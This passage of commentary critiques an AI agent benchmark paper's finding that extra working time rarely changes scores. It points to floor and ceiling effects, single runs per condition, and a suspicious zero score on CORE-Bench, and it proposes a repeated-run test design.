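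Floor and ceiling effects complicate one of the paper's secondary findings, that more time rarely changes the score. The longest time requested for each task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same at both for 62 to 64% of tasks. Many of those scores were near the minimum or maximum, which left little room for a difference to show. The three agents averaged between 3 and 11% on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and 86 to 96% on the science questions. Fable scored zero on all 36 of its CORE-Bench runs, which by Anthropic's rule of thumb is reason to suspect a fault in the set-up, although Astra scored 34%. These three benchmarks supply 58 of the 222 tasks.

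Where scores had room to change, the requested working time could matter a lot. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour. But each agent ran each task only once at each length, so luck could explain any single change. A fairer test would run every task several times at the shortest length, keep the tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds, and compare fresh runs at that length and a longer one.
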